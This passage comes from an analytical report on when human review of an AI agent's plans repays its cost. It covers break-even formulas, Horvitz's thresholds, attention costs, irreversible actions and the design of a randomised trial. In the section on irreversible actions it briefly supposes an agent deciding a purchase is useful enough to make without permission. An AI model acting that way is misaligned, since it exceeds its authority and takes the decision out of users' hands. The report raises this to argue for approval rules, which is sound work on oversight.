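$$q > \frac{h + \dfrac{t}{C(s_1-s_0)}}{d+h}$$

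If each failure loses 30 minutes, a one-minute review repays its time only if the flaw rate is above 17%, and a two-minute review only if it is above 24%. The table varies only the flaw rate and the time lost per failure, and keeps the example's other values.

| Flawed first plans | Change in success | Longest worthwhile review, 30-minute failures | Longest worthwhile review, two-hour failures |
|---|---|---|---|
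| 5% | −1.8 points | None | None |
| 10% | +0.4 points | 7 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20% | +4.8 points | 1.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 30% | +9.2 points | 2.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 50% | +18 points | 5.4 minutes | 22 minutes |

A team can also use the formula to choose what to improve. At a 30% flaw rate, raising the repair rate from 50% to 70% adds 4.8 percentage points to the success rate, while halving the damage rate adds only 1.4. At a 5% flaw rate, the same increase in the repair rate adds 0.8 points, and review still does net harm. Halving the damage rate adds 1.9 points, just enough for review to break even. As agents produce fewer flawed plans, features that stop users from spoiling good plans become more valuable than features that help them find flaws.

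The formula's main simplification is that it counts a repaired plan as fully sound and a damaged one as no better than a plan the agent got wrong. In practice, a user may fix only one of two flaws, or remove a detail that the agent can find again by itself. The formula also leaves out anything the user learns from the plan that helps later, such as where to look when the result seems wrong.

### The older reasoning behind the formula

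Long before there were language-model agents, researchers worked out when software should act for a user, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. It then compared the expected value of helping with that of doing nothing.

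There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and $l$ the loss from acting when they don't, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is better when the probability that the user wants help is above

$$p^* = \frac{l}{b+l}$$

If unwanted help costs the user one unit of annoyance and wanted help saves three, the system should act above a probability of 25%.

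The break-even rate for plan review has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. Reviewing a sound plan corresponds to unwanted help and lowers success by $h(s_1-s_0)$ on average, while reviewing a flawed plan corresponds to wanted help and raises it by $d(s_1-s_0)$. Substituting these values into the threshold gives $h/(d+h)$.

Horvitz also included asking the user as an option. A question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one, so asking works best when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds, which users could set. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

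The thresholds can change with the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the system should be more certain before it acts. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more if the system fails to help.

LookOut made a separate estimate for each message, and an agent could do the same for each plan. In the running example, the agent would request a two-minute review only when it estimated the chance of a flaw to be above 24%. This would spare users from reading most of the sound plans. But the agent would need to identify its doubtful plans, and most of the models in *Ambig-SWE* were bad at recognising even requests that lacked most of their details.

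Zhou and colleagues point out that Horvitz's approach covers single decisions, not long tasks where each step depends on earlier ones. Horvitz's approach is enough for one review at the start, but deciding where to put several checkpoints requires a model like the one Zhou and colleagues use.

### Pricing a failure and a minute of attention

The loss from a failure is the time spent recovering from it, plus any harm the wrong result does before someone notices. A few tasks may account for most of the total loss, so a team shouldn't rely on the average.

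Suppose a failure would waste 5 minutes on each of nine tasks and 300 minutes on a tenth, with the other values as before. If users spend two minutes reviewing every plan, the ten reviews take 20 minutes and save about 32. If they review only the plan for the 300-minute task, they spend 2 minutes and save about 28. Reviewing every plan repays its time, but the net saving is about 12 minutes, compared with about 26 for reviewing only that one plan.

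*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing between an agent and a chat tool. The agent is the better choice when its advantage in reliability exceeds its extra time and friction, divided by the average loss from a failure. The paper applies the rule to each task separately, so the answer depends on how many tasks would cause large losses if they failed.

If all tasks are alike, the formula favours reviewing either every plan or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for individual actions, but only when errors don't spread from one action to the next. In its model, the expected cost per action is

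$$c(1-a) + xa(1+\beta a)$$

where $a$ is the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of reviewing one, $x$ the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ the extent to which unreviewed errors compound. When they do compound, reviewing some of the actions can be best. In the paper's examples, people should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is four-fifths. These are illustrations of a conceptual model, not estimates from data.

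Some minutes of attention also bother people more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden of an agent's questions by counting each question as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. For example, an agent can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but it does need to ask them to approve a replacement. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with this measure about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding ties.

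In tests with eight models and simulated customers, Zhang and colleagues limited agents to between one and three questions. This reduced the demand on user attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. On average, reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and attention demand from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 100-point scales. The limit is therefore worthwhile for a user who values saving one point of attention at more than about 0.3 points of reward.

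Zhang and colleagues report such break-even values because users differ in how much they value their attention. A team could do the same for plan review by publishing how many minutes of attention each extra success takes and letting each department decide whether it is worth the time.

### What the four-group experiment implies

In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who both reviewed the plan and confirmed each action had a success rate two percentage points higher than the autonomous run, and took about 1.67 extra minutes per task. That is about 83 minutes for each extra success (1.67 / 0.02), so this much involvement saves time only if a failure wastes more than that.

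The time needed per extra success is very uncertain. With the same standard deviation used earlier for these groups, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −4 to +8 points. At the upper end, each extra success would take about 20 minutes, and at the lower end the extra time would lead to more failures. The figure for extra time is also only the payment adjustment mentioned earlier, not a measurement of plan review. With plan review alone, the success rate was seven points lower than in the autonomous run, so on those figures review would not be worth the time, however serious a failure would be.

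Two of the tasks give a rough idea of how repair compares with damage. Plan review alone raised success by 10 points on the currency task, where the first plan was flawed, and lowered it by 20 points on the alarm task, where the first plan was sound. These are estimates of $d(s_1-s_0)$ and $h(s_1-s_0)$, so the break-even flaw rate is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.10+0.20} \approx 67\%$$

Reviewers like these would do more harm than good unless at least two-thirds of the plans were flawed. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the currency repair depended on an odd rule about one action per step, and two tasks are too few to establish a general rate. But it is so far from the 9% in the invented example that a team would be unwise to use either figure.

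The time worth spending on review also depends on the type of flaw. In the experiment, the agent succeeded in 1.8% of runs with the worst plans, 59% with middling plans and 66.7% with the best. If every flaw were of the worst kind, $s_1 - s_0$ would be 65 points, and with the example's other values a 30-minute failure would justify 2.2 minutes of review, compared with only 8 points and 16 seconds if every flaw were middling. Both gaps are rough because each rating covers a different mix of tasks.

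### When a mistake can't be undone

Irreversible harm can justify a long review even when the harm is rare. Suppose plan review lowers the chance of deleting a shared archive from 0.4% to 0.2%, and rebuilding the archive would take 40 hours (2,400 minutes). Preventing those deletions saves an average of 0.002 × 2,400 = 4.8 minutes per task, plus any time saved by preventing ordinary failures.

It is hard to know whether review really lowers the chance of deleting an archive. A trial would need almost 12,000 tasks in each group to detect that difference reliably, and the agents would delete dozens of archives during the trial. Some losses, such as publishing a patient's records, also can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

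A fixed rule is therefore better than a calculation for these actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, and generally not for reversible ones. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs interruptions, questions and rollbacks against the benefits of a task, but requires authorisation however large the benefits are. Otherwise, an agent could decide that a purchase was useful enough to make without permission.

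Such a rule may not require many stops. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions were irreversible. The stop should come just before the irreversible action, as with the non-refundable ticket.

### When the user is away

How long a plan waits for an absent user depends on how often the user checks in. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a user who is available in each period with probability $a$, so an agent waits $1/a$ periods on average. If the user checks messages in a quarter of ten-minute periods, the average wait is 40 minutes.

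In the running example, a two-minute review saves 0.76 minutes of attention overall. If the review involves a 40-minute wait, it is worthwhile only for someone who would accept more than 50 minutes of delay to save one minute of attention. That delay might be acceptable for an overnight report, but not for a reply to a waiting customer.

Failures cause delays too. If a failed run delays the result by a full day, preventing 9.2 failures per 100 tasks saves an average of 132 minutes per task, far more than the 40-minute wait adds. The team should compare both delays before deciding against review because the user is away.

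The agent can also do something useful while it waits. Wang and colleagues study agents that lack a piece of information, which they can look for in old records or request from a person. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first. If it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, it should ask immediately and work while it waits. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost falls.

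A travel agent could likewise search for flights while its plan waits for approval, provided it books nothing. The stop is then technically a checkpoint before booking, and the user sees real flights and prices along with the plan.

### When one person supervises several agents

Reviewing one agent's plan keeps the others waiting. If five plans arrive together and each takes three minutes to review, the second agent waits three minutes for its review to start, the third waits six, and the last waits twelve. The agents wait a total of 30 minutes, in addition to the 15 minutes the user spends reading.

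The loss from waiting depends on which agent has to wait. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents cannot continue until a person answers them. Delaying one loses four units per period and delaying the other loses one, so the person should answer the more urgent agent first. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person loses two units.

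Urgency alone doesn't always give the right order. In another example, task A is four times as urgent as task B, but agent A has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records, while agent B has only a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task, C, whose answer isn't in any record, the person should answer B first while agent A searches, because agent A will probably find its answer and leave the person free for C.

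In plan review, this is a reason to spend the user's time on plans that only the user can judge. An agent that can test its own plan, or have software check it, should do so before asking the user to review it.

Wang and colleagues' scheduling method accounts for these interactions. In tests on 864 made-up sets of three or four tasks, it reduced average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules. However, Wang and colleagues assume that every human answer is correct. Reviewers sometimes make plans worse, and a user with a long queue might well do so more often.

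### A trial with three groups

The most reliable way to find out whether plan review pays is to assign tasks to different arrangements at random. A reasonable trial would work like this:

1. **Choose the tasks before the agent plans them.** The team takes a random sample of its ordinary work, including easy tasks, and groups similar ones together. Each user writes down what a correct result must contain.
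2. **Assign them at random.** Within each group of similar tasks, a third go to an autonomous run, a third to plan review and a third to step-by-step confirmation. The model, tools and instructions stay the same, and the agent writes and saves a plan in all three arrangements.
3. **Give everyone the same end check.** Users inspect the finished result and can ask for corrections, whichever arrangement they had.
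4. **Log attention time and elapsed time separately.** Both clocks run until the user accepts a result or gives up.
5. **Grade the results blind.** The graders see the requirements and the result, but not the plan, the log or the arrangement.
6. **Record harmful edits and recovery.** Two people rate the first and final versions of each plan without knowing which is which. The team also records when the user noticed, located and corrected each mistake, and how long the agent took to redo the work.

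Reviewing a plan may remind a user of a requirement they forgot to state, such as landing by ten. If graders use only the original list of requirements, they will miss this benefit. But if only users who review a plan can add to the list, graders will hold their results to a stricter standard than everyone else's. A fair solution is to ask all users the same questions after the run and grade against the extended list.

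Attention time is harder to measure than elapsed time, because someone may leave a plan open while doing something else. In an analysis of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) counted every ten-minute window in which a user typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the user was active in several sessions, to avoid counting the same minutes repeatedly.

Ten-minute windows are too coarse for plan review, though. The method might record no time for a user who reads carefully for four minutes and clicks "approve" without typing, yet it records ten minutes for a user who types one correction in twenty seconds. The team should instead log when the user opens the plan, edits it, switches to another window and approves it.

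The plan ratings give $q$, $d$ and $h$, and the graded results give $s_1$ and $s_0$. But the main result should be a direct comparison of the groups' task success and total attention time, which doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions. The formula then helps explain the result. If review didn't help, for instance, the team can see whether users missed the flaws, introduced new ones, or repaired plans the agent couldn't carry out anyway.

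If the work can be repeated safely, the team can learn more by running the original version of each edited plan in a copy of the system. If the original succeeds and the edited version fails, the edit may have caused the failure. Plans that the user approved unchanged don't need a second run. Running both versions of an edited plan several times helps account for chance.

### How many tasks the trial needs

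The number of tasks depends mostly on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. To detect a rise from 54% to 64%, this comes to about 375.

| Rise to detect | Tasks per group |
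|---|---|
| 54% to 64% | 375 |
| 54% to 59% | 1,540 |
| 54% to 56% | 9,700 |

The last row shows the gain that He and colleagues found with both kinds of involvement. Few organisations could run a trial large enough to confirm it, and few would need to, because a team can calculate in advance how large a gain would make up for the time spent on review. If plan review takes two minutes and a failure wastes 30, the success rate has to rise by at least 6.7 percentage points.

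The figure of 375 assumes one main comparison, chosen in advance, such as plan review against an autonomous run. To compare all three arrangements with each other at a stricter threshold, the team needs about 500 tasks per group.

Tasks from the same person aren't fully independent, because some people write better requests and read more carefully. This matters most if the team assigns people rather than tasks to the groups. If each person did ten tasks and the correlation between their results was 0.1, the team would need 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 710 per group. Giving every user some tasks under each arrangement avoids most of that problem, although reviewing plans may teach people to write better requests for the autonomous runs.

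### How a trial can mislead

Even a large trial can give the wrong answer if the team chooses the tasks, timings or reviewers badly. The team can detect most of these problems in the data.

| Problem | Likely effect | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The team tests only faulty runs | Review looks too good | Flaws are much more common than in ordinary logs, and there are few sound plans to damage |
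| The timings leave out failed runs | The autonomous run looks too fast | There are fewer timings than tasks, especially in the group with the most failures |
| People use review only on hard tasks | Review usually looks too bad | Reviewed tasks were already longer or more complex before the agent wrote a plan |
| Reviewers know that someone is watching | Review looks too good | Reading times and repair rates start high and then fall, or are higher than in ordinary use |
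| People avoid an arrangement they dislike | Could go either way | One group has more refusals, withdrawn tasks or unfinished runs |

Testing review only on flawed plans can make it look helpful when it is harmful in ordinary work. In the running example, review would raise success by 40 points if every plan tested were flawed, but the same reviewers would lower it by 1.8 points in ordinary work, where 5% of plans are flawed. Researchers often include extra errors to study how people handle them, as Zhou and colleagues did in six of every seven trials. That is a sensible way to measure repair, but the team then has to measure damage on sound plans separately and weight the two results by how often flawed and sound plans occur in real work.

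Leaving out failed runs can reverse the time comparison. Suppose a successful autonomous run takes five minutes of the user's attention, plan review adds two, and a failure adds another 30. If the team times only the successes, review appears two minutes slower. With failures included, the average is 15.2 minutes for the autonomous run and 14.4 with review, so review is about 45 seconds faster. Reporting the median time can hide the same difference, because most of the time goes to the minority of runs that fail.

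Random assignment should prevent people from saving review for hard tasks, but users may still skip an assigned review or add an unassigned one. The team should compare the groups as originally assigned, because moving tasks with skipped reviews into the autonomous group brings back the bias that random assignment removed.

People can also undermine random assignment by choosing which tasks to submit. In an update on its trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) reports that more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made the tools look less helpful than they were. It also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Its timings were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. In a trial of plan review, someone who hates waiting for approvals might hold back urgent tasks, so the team should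 record every task before revealing whether its plan will be reviewed.

Reviewers may read more carefully than usual if they know that researchers will study their edits. The team should still tell them about the trial, but run it long enough for the novelty to wear off and compare the first weeks with the last. It can also add a few plans with known flaws, in a test system where they can do no harm, and check whether reviewers catch fewer of them over time. The main results should exclude these plans because they would raise the flaw rate.
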